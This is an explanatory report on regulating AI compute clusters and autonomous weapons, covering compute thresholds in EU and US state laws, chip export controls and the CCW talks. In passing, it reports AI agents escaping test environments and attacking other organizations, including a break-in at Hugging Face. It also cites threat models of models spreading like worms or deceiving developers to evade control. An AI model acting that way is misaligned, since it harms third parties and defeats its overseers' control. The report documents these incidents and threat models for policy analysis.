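# Regulating compute clusters and lethal autonomous weapons: proposals, monitoring and enforcement

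## What compute clusters and autonomous weapons are, and why both became targets of policy

A compute cluster is a large group of AI chips linked by fast connections so that they can work on one job. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. People concerned with AI safety have proposed legal limits on both. Governments would track, license or cap the computing power ("compute") used to train advanced AI models. They would also ban some autonomous weapons outright and require human control over the rest. Both kinds of limit apply to physical objects (chips and buildings for clusters, drones and munitions for weapons).

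### How a cluster trains a model

Nearly all advanced AI models today are neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. Training means setting those weights. Roughly, software feeds a language model a passage of text, and the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of a word (a "token"). The software compares those probabilities with the actual next token, calculates which small change to each weight would have reduced the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Later stages, in which developers adjust the model using chosen examples or scored tasks, also count as training because they change the weights.

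One chip cannot hold such a model and would need centuries to process the text, so engineers divide the work among many chips. Some chips hold different slices of the network, others hold copies of a slice and process different batches, and at every step the chips exchange results so that the copies stay the same. Because of this constant exchange, the connections between chips matter as well as their number. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), the standard statement of the case for regulating AI through compute, uses "cluster" for any amount of compute that works as a single system, even a scattered one. It adds that AI clusters usually sit together in large data centers because communication over distance is inefficient.

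Inference means running a finished model, with its weights fixed, to generate new tokens from a user's text. One copy needs perhaps a few dozen chips, Sastry and colleagues estimate, whereas a large training run takes tens of thousands. But millions of people use the popular models at once, so inference takes a lot of computing in total. Company figures from around 2019 to 2021, collected in the same paper, put inference at 60% of Google's machine-learning energy use and 90% of the machine-learning work at Amazon's cloud business. Those figures are old, and the balance between training and inference can shift because many of the same chips can do either job.

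Two units recur in every proposal, and they are easy to mix up. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. A training run has a total in FLOP, while a chip or a cluster has a speed in FLOP per second. Engineers estimate the total for a standard language model with a rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token, with about two to process the token and about four to work out the corrections to the weights. Training a model with 500 billion weights on 30 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

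Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), by the research organization Epoch AI, defines one unit as the peak performance of a single H100, a data-center chip from the American company Nvidia. Epoch AI uses a peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8-bit precision, which stores each number less precisely so that the chip can work faster.

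The largest known site by this measure in late November 2026 was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI estimates its capacity at about 1.475 million H100-equivalents and the power for its computing equipment at 1,246 megawatts. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which also puts about four in five of the power estimates within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The record was about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and has doubled roughly every seven months since.

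A United States executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs larger than 10^26 FLOP. At peak speed, a run of that size would take a single H100 about 1,600 years and all of Colossus 2 less than ten hours. Real runs take far longer because chips do not sustain their peak speed, and a site's owner may split it among many jobs and customers. Epoch counts neighboring buildings under one owner or operator as a single data center whether or not a network joins them, so a "data center" in its tables may hold several clusters.

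### Four properties that make compute governable

More compute has reliably produced better models. The compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months after 2010, and Sastry and colleagues put the total growth at a factor of 350 million over 13 years. Researchers have also found "scaling laws", in which each tenfold increase in compute cuts a model's average prediction error by about the same proportion. Predicting when a particular skill will appear is much harder. Compute is therefore important, but regulating it is practical only if regulators can find, count and withhold it. Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make this possible.

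A frontier compute cluster is detectable because it fills buildings the size of several football fields and needs its own power supply and cooling. Researchers at Epoch AI estimate the capacity of data centers from satellite pictures of chillers and cooling towers. The paper discusses clusters of a few dozen megawatts, and a site of more than 1,000 megawatts is harder to hide. But according to the paper, an owner could put a data center underground or inside another industrial plant, and an inspector who found the building would still not know what the chips were computing. Epoch AI also estimated that its public catalog covered only 26% of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2026, though it had looked for the largest sites first.

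Compute is excludable, meaning whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them. Training a model requires owning or renting chips, and while one customer is using a chip, nobody else can. Data and algorithms are harder to restrict, since anyone can copy a published method at almost no cost. The paper's example is the RSA encryption method, which the United States government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s.

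Compute is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips, and each type has a known speed, memory and connection bandwidth. Lawmakers can therefore write numerical thresholds into rules. These thresholds measure hardware or a training run, however, and Sastry and colleagues call training compute only a rough proxy for what a model can do.

Compute also comes from few suppliers. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties, but do not rate data, algorithms or skilled people "high" on any of them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* later gave nearly the same list of properties and added that compute is necessary.

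The argument covers only industrial quantities of compute. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute, notes in its summary of the paper that AI chips for data centers made up less than 1% of all high-end chips in 2022, so a rule on them could leave phones, game consoles and small university clusters alone. But such a narrow rule misses dangerous systems that need little compute, such as specialized AI for military use, an example Sastry and colleagues give. A drone that recognizes a vehicle can carry its computer on board, so any rule for it has to start from what the weapon does.

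### What makes a weapon autonomous

International talks on these weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose parties decide by consensus. Its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) has spent years on a definition. In its *Rolling text* (2025), the group provisionally agreed to describe such a weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in any of these tasks. A weapon still counts if a person set the target description beforehand, or if it only injures people or damages objects. A few months before that draft, Liu (2025) listed the definition among the main disagreements between states in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

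The definition depends on what the weapon does, regardless of how it looks or whether it uses AI. In practice, as the Turkish news channel Anews notes, the person who activates the weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, when, or where.

News reports often confuse autonomous weapons with two kinds of military technology that fall outside the definition. With a remotely piloted drone, a person far away watches the video, picks the target and fires. With a decision-support system, software analyzes intelligence and suggests targets to a commander, who decides whether to attack. One concern is that officers will approve these suggestions without much thought, but they still make the decision to attack.

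Military writers use another vocabulary too, which places the human relative to the "loop" of finding a target, deciding and firing:

- human in the loop: the system may find and track a target, but it fires only after a person approves that attack;
- human on the loop: the system attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it;
- human out of the loop: the system attacks and nobody is in a position to stop it.

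Under the expert group's wording, a weapon with a human on the loop is still autonomous, because it can complete an attack without any action by the supervisor. Many navies have had such weapons for decades. In its automatic mode, the American Phalanx gun detects and shoots at missiles approaching a ship in less time than a sailor would need to approve each burst. The loop terms also don't specify how much the human knows or how long he has to decide. Negotiators therefore use "human control" to mean the human judgment over an attack that a rule would require, but they disagree about which adjective should go with it. Campaigners have long asked for "meaningful" control, while the expert group's draft uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

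Autonomous weapons also differ in whether they target people (anti-personnel) or things such as missiles, tanks, radars or warships (anti-materiel). The difference depends on the target profile, the pattern of shape, heat or movement that the weapon's sensors look for. A weapon that looks for tanks is therefore anti-materiel, even though it will kill the crew. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) draws the same line in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which proposes a ban on weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" and on those whose target profile otherwise represents people. The ICRC would restrict the remaining weapons to objects that are military by nature. A civilian bus carrying soldiers is a lawful target only during the trip, so a weapon with the bus on its target list might strike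 when the bus is protected.

### The open letters of 2015 and 2023

Autonomous weapons became a target of policy before compute clusters did. On July 28, 2015, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh presented the *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. The letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, and the institute's president, Max Tegmark, helped organize it. In *Open letter on AI weapons*, Tegmark (2015) reported more than 1,700 signatures from AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 from others. The total has since passed 34,000.

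The signatories argued that if any major power pressed ahead with autonomous weapons, an arms race would follow. Because the weapons need no rare materials, they would be cheap enough for every significant military power to mass-produce, and in time they would reach the black market, where terrorists and warlords could buy them. The signatories asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". They also feared that AI weapons would turn the public against their whole field. Their concern that the materials are easy to get contrasts with the case for regulating compute, where Sastry and colleagues think large training runs are governable because the ingredients are scarce.

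The Future of Life Institute turned to large-scale training in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated March 22, a little over a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories, 31,810 by the institute's count, called on all AI laboratories to begin a public and verifiable pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. They gave no figure in FLOP, so "more powerful" was left to judgment. Their list of institutions to build in the meantime included tracking of "large pools of computational capability". They also quoted an OpenAI statement that developers might at some point need to agree to slow the growth of compute for new models.

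No such pause followed, but the executive order of October 2023 set compute thresholds above which training runs and clusters had to be reported. In November of that year, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty with a global compute cap, above which training would be illegal. In 2025 the institute published a further statement, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. The statement has more than 134,000 signatures.

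### What each limit is meant to prevent

The main fear behind limits on training is that people will lose control of a very capable system that pursues goals its developers never intended, and will be unable to correct it or shut it down. Sastry and colleagues describe a model that spreads through computer networks like a worm, and note that mismanaging such risks might lead to human disempowerment or extinction. They give two reasons to act during training and not only when a product reaches the market. First, a finished model is a file, which a thief can copy and run on comparatively few chips, out of a regulator's sight. Second, a dangerous model, perhaps with access to its own weights, could do harm inside the company that made it before release.

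Limits on autonomous weapons are meant to prevent several harms, including unlawful killing. The law of armed conflict requires an attacker to tell civilians from combatants, to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and to take precautions. Supporters of new rules doubt that a machine can make these judgments. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, also warns of eroding accountability, since it may be hard to say who is responsible for an attack that no person chose.

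Another concern is that autonomous weapons could make killing on a large scale cheap. An army that needs a pilot for each drone can fly only as many drones at once as it has pilots, and autonomy removes that limit. The 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons said they would be ideal for assassinating people, subduing populations and selectively killing an ethnic group.

The remaining fear is accidental escalation. If a weapon on a tense border misreads its sensors and fires, the other side cannot easily tell a malfunction from an order. If that side also relies on automatic systems, the exchange may grow before either government understands what happened. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's list of risks that experts see in the competition over AI includes faster integration of AI into military systems and instability that could draw major powers into direct confrontation. The CCW's expert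 group was addressing smaller accidents when it recommended understandable controls, written doctrine and training for operators, partly to reduce "the risk of unintended engagements".

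## Laws that attach safety duties to training compute

Four laws use training compute to decide which AI developers owe special safety duties: the European Union's AI Act and statutes in California, New York and Illinois. Once the compute used to train a model passes a set number of FLOP, its developer must do things like publish a safety plan, test the model, guard its weights against theft and report accidents. None of the laws limits how large a training run can be. A compute cap would, but so far it is only a proposal.

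It is hard for a law to pick out dangerous models directly, because nobody knows exactly what a model can do until someone has trained and tested it. Its developer does, however, have to budget the compute in advance. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, therefore treats a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". The threshold sets aside the great majority of models with little effort, and for the few that remain it triggers duties that should produce better evidence about risk.

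### Counting the FLOP

The rule of thumb for a standard language model, 6 × weights × tokens, is enough to place most models. (Much of the literature calls the weights "parameters".) Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and the three American states use 10^26. The model's training compute was nearly four times the EU threshold and 38% of the American one. With the same data, Meta would have needed a model of about 1.07 trillion weights to reach 10^26. A developer chooses the number of weights and the amount of data before training starts, so it can calculate the compute in advance with simple arithmetic.

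The rule covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, no agreed standard exists for measuring training compute, and published estimates usually leave out test runs and later fine-tuning. But the EU counts the compute for all activities meant to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material that another model produces). The state laws count the original run plus fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training on scored attempts at a task) and other material changes, but do not mention synthetic data. A model pre-trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP would therefore cross the states' threshold if later stages added more than 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

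### The EU AI Act

The AI Act puts basic duties on everyone who provides a general-purpose AI model in the EU, such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training content. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A provider may argue that its model poses no such risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the European Commission may classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users.

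A provider must notify the Commission when it knows that it is developing such a model. It must then assess and reduce the systemic risks, run evaluations, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware that holds it. These risks include help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Most of the affected providers have signed a code of practice that describes how to meet these duties.

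The duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The Commission acts through its AI Office, which can demand documents, get access to a model to test it, and order a provider to reduce a risk. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also have a model withdrawn or recalled, as it notes in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. This is the closest the Act comes to forbidding a large model, but the Commission cannot do it just because a model crosses the threshold.

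### The American laws

The United States set the first legal compute threshold in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. The order covered training runs above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. It also required owners to report any cluster able to perform more than 10^20 FLOP per second, about the peak speed of 50,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025. California's governor had already vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill with its own compute threshold.

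California's second attempt, SB 53, has been in force since January 1, 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, defines two groups of companies. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained or started to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any critical safety incident within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger, it must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

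Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means the risk of a single incident in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute by helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Large developers must also regularly send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models, so the statute covers some models before release.

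Under SB 53, a developer writes its own framework, and the statute gives no official the power to reject a weak one. The developer's report on a new model must state details such as its languages and intended uses, but need not give a FLOP figure. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify who is covered. The department can only recommend changes to the legislature.

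The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model breaks out of a test and hacks another company, without hurting anyone or doing catastrophic damage, the developer has to report it only if the model deceived the developer to get around its controls. The deception must also have occurred outside a test designed to provoke it and shown a materially higher catastrophic risk.

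New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it, and the amended version closely follows California's law. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The laws differ mainly in who administers them. New York is setting up an office for this inside the Department of Financial Services, and the office shares enforcement with the attorney general, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation.

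Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first of these state laws to require an outside audit. Each large developer must hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the one the governor signed, sets out how such an audit would work. Auditors get access to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted ones, though the developer may make them read these on its premises and forbid copying. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The developer then publishes a redacted copy of the report within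 30 days. This version also shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. Such an auditor can find that a company ignored its own framework, which in California would probably take a whistleblower or a lawsuit to establish.

| Law | Threshold | Duties apply from | Maximum fine | Enforced by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | August 2, 2025 (enforcement from August 2, 2026) | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | European Commission's AI Office |
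| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation | Attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | January 1, 2027 | $1 million per violation | Attorney general and an office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP | January 1, 2027 (audits from January 1, 2028) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Attorney general |

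The American fines are small for companies of this size. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for the "large" group, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue. In California the fine applies only to large developers, so a start-up with a huge training budget and little revenue has some duties under SB 53 but faces no such fine for ignoring them.

### The dispute over compute as a proxy for risk

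The best-known defense of these laws is *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler. They argue that training compute is the best first filter available because it is easy to estimate and roughly tracks what a model can do. It can also be estimated before training, so a regulator can step in before any harm occurs. Capability tests come later, cost more than estimating compute and can miss some capabilities. Heim and Koessler don't claim that compute measures risk, and they would base the choice of precautions on closer study of each model.

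Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed compute threshold to be of much use. Developers keep producing small models that outperform much larger older ones, thanks to better data and training methods. If governments use thresholds at all, she recommends updating them as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk.

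Both sides regard compute as an imperfect proxy, but they disagree about how quickly it will become unreliable and whether it is still worth using until then.

Better algorithms are the clearest problem for fixed thresholds. Research cited in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* found that algorithmic progress improves language models as much as doubling their training compute every nine months would. Suppose some dangerous ability took 10^26 FLOP in October 2023, when the executive order set that figure as its threshold. At this rate it would take half as much nine months later and a sixteenth after three years, or about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below even the European threshold. The rate is an average over past progress and may not hold for any particular ability, but if it is roughly right, a fixed threshold that starts at the right level will be ten times too high after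 about two and a half years.

Supporters can reply that the first developer to reach a new ability will still need a very large training run, which the threshold will cover. Researchers and governments can then use the years before others catch up to study the ability and prepare defenses. This seems right to the extent that new abilities are the main worry, but the threshold does little about older ones. If a model above the threshold can help someone make a biological weapon, a model below it may be able to do the same a few years later. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation.

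A fixed threshold also covers more and more models that are not a concern. At the past growth rate of four- to fivefold a year, the training compute of a typical notable model rises from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in roughly a year and a half. Developers of models that are no longer close to the frontier then have the same duties as developers of the leading models. Lawmakers could raise the threshold, but that would exempt more of the small, efficient models in Hooker's argument.

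There is also no particular reason to think that danger begins at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Practical abilities sometimes appear in jumps as compute grows. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic, but performance rose well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement. Either way, a regulator can't determine a model's abilities from its FLOP count.

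Compute used after pre-training has further complicated laws based on training compute. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, a weaker model overall that came out about six months earlier. Epoch believed OpenAI had found that extra post-training on a smaller model helped more than a bigger pre-training run. It expected the drop to be temporary and GPT-6 to use more compute again.

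The GPT-5 case is evidence against using compute to rank models. It is a weaker objection to a legal threshold, which only separates the models above it from those below. A threshold well below both models covers both, so the reversal matters only if the threshold falls between them. The lower European threshold reduces this risk but covers more models.

Inference compute is harder to account for. Developers can get better answers from a finished model, without raising its training total, by letting it write long chains of reasoning or make many attempts. None of the four laws counts the compute that customers use in this way, although the EU's count includes inference used to generate synthetic training data. Adding all inference to the total would not help much, because the amount of inference mostly measures how popular a model is.

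On this evidence, a compute threshold is a reasonable way to identify companies that regulators should question, but it is a bad test of whether a given model is dangerous. The state laws use it mainly to identify companies, though whether questioning them has any effect depends on the regulator. The laws' revenue test limits the heavier duties to large companies.

### The Commission's first months of enforcement

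The European Commission is the only one of these regulators with broad powers to inspect models, and it has moved cautiously. During the first year it held informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers. It planned to continue them after August 2, 2026, and to reserve its formal powers for cases the dialogues did not resolve. A procedural regulation that followed on August 10 covers how providers must give access to a model, how the Commission appoints independent experts and how a company can defend itself before it is fined. The AI Office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent scientists and a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

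The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data and had stayed out of the informal talks. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their stricter duties. The requests come with a deadline and a warning that the Commission can fine companies for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can conduct its own evaluation of the model.

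Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Portuguese reporters in November that all the companies had answered the safety questions and that her staff were analyzing the replies. On November 6 the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that escaped from test environments and attacked other organizations. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which had affected Europe. In the best-known case, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July.

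Companies had filed incident reports as the Act requires, but Virkkunen said that these did not add up to an overall picture and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she also said the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. A compute threshold is meant to identify companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, so the gaps she described were not a failure of the threshold.

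It is also unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act mainly regulates models placed on the European market, and an unreleased model may not count as one. SB 53 is clearer because it expressly covers risks from internal use, though its definition of an incident would exclude many escapes.

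As of early December 2026, all known enforcement steps were requests for information. Virkkunen said that such requests always come first and that formal investigations are possible. In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society and other groups, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, asked the Commission to be ready to use its powers up to fines and removal from the market. Their other main complaint, summarized by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, is that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify those declarations, including the compute figures. Providers currently count their own FLOPs, so one that understated its count could stay out of the stricter class until somebody checked.

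## Export controls and location checks on AI chips

AI chips pass through factories in several countries before anyone can train a model on them, and governments can stop them on the way. Since October 2022 the United States has required licenses to export advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China. The EU and state laws rely on what developers declare about their training runs, while these controls rely on officials knowing where a chip goes after its first sale, which has proved difficult.

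### A supply chain with few suppliers

Nvidia designs its chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, building up the circuits layer by layer on a silicon wafer. TSMC prints the finest layers with extreme ultraviolet light, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The processor also needs memory fast enough to keep it supplied with data. Three companies make this "high-bandwidth memory": SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Finally, TSMC or a contractor mounts the processor and the memory side by side in one package.

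TSMC made over 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. A government that can give orders to TSMC, ASML and the memory makers can therefore decide who gets advanced AI chips. The United States claims that power through its "foreign direct product" rules, which Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains. If American technology, software or equipment went into making a product, American export law can apply to it, even if the product never enters the United States. A December 2024 version covers chipmaking machines that contain any American chip, and officials presume that every chipmaking machine does.

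### From the 2022 controls to the H200 licenses

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the first controls on October 7, 2022. Its stated reasons concerned weapons of mass destruction, faster military decisions, "autonomous military systems" and human rights abuses, according to a press release quoted in Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022).

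The first rule covered chips that were both powerful and quick to exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China chips with slower connections. In October 2023 BIS replaced the connection speed test with one for performance density, which is computing performance relative to the chip's area. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, the update also extended license requirements to 43 countries, because Chinese buyers were getting chips through third countries. Controls on high-bandwidth memory followed in December 2024.

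In its last week in office, the Biden administration published the "diffusion" rule, which would have required a license to export advanced chips to any country, with exemptions for eighteen allies. Most other countries could import chips up to a national cap, and BIS would normally refuse licenses for the most sensitive countries. The rule also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models (Mondaq, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, 2025). Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of it. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026.

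President Trump then loosened the controls on China itself. In December 2025 he said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into law on January 15, 2026. Before, BIS presumed that it would deny such licenses, whereas now it decides case by case for chips below two limits. One limit is on memory bandwidth and the other on "total processing performance" (TPP), which is roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 or H200:

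1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP

The limit is 21,000. Nvidia's newer B200, from the Blackwell generation, comes to about 36,000 and stays under the presumption of denial.

The exporter must certify that the sale will not make American customers wait longer, and that shipments of the product to China will not exceed 50% of shipments to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of each batch. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers so that nobody on a prohibited list rents the chips remotely.

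By May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records described in Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. If all of them were H200s, they would equal about 60% of the capacity of Colossus 2. But none had shipped by then, mainly because Beijing was discouraging companies from buying them. In July, a Commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, according to Quaggin (2026), *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. China started letting in limited numbers in August.

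Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers for the quarter that ended on October 25, then said in November that it had stopped shipping them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips is $4,000 each, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. Either most of those chips must have been sold in some other way or the count is wrong. In both cases, Chinese import policy held back H200s more than American export policy did for most of 2026.

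### Renting chips abroad, and the bills in Congress

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centers in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand imported large numbers of chips and sold computing time to customers in China, apparently within the law as officials then enforced it.

A BIS rule in force since November 19, 2026 is meant to end this. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center worldwide that gives companies based in China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s. At peak speed, a cluster of that size would take about 77 days to perform 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, and a little over two years to reach the American state laws' threshold of 10^26. The rule counts "linked data centers" together, according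 to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), so dividing the work among connected sites doesn't avoid the limit.

Data centers that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) mentions an exception for American-owned companies that file monthly reports.

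BIS may not have the authority to do all this. It used to tell companies that selling computing time was not an export, since the seller ships nothing to the user. It also supported a bill to give it power over such services, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) raises this point, as would, probably, a company that challenges the rule in court.

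Congress may settle part of the question. As of December 4, leaders of both chambers had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defense act, which Congress had not yet passed. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, describes them:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to advanced chips abroad. (Lau and colleagues describe the ban in a revised draft as permanent.)
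- The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad.
- The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking tools by companies such as ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. American officials would negotiate with allied governments first and impose the controls on foreign companies afterwards.

A similar effort failed in 2025 after Nvidia lobbied against it. The politics changed in autumn 2026, when reports linked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company under investigation for smuggling. American officials suspected the former executive of working for Chinese intelligence. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its Entity List, an export blacklist, on November 23.

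### How many chips reach China illegally

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. Investigators see the cases they catch, and researchers have to guess at the rest.

Court cases provide the firmest evidence of chip smuggling, though many are still only accusations. In late 2025 American prosecutors charged smuggling rings with trying to send more than $160 million worth of Nvidia processors to China. In March 2026 they charged three people with conspiring to smuggle AI chips worth billions of dollars, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that on October 1 authorities arrested a man accused of sending more than $300 million of servers to China with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore. It also cites a Reuters figure of at least $7.5 billion in Nvidia chips that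 the former Megaspeed executive allegedly helped send to Chinese companies, or roughly 190,000 to 250,000 chips at an approximate price of $30,000 to $40,000 each.

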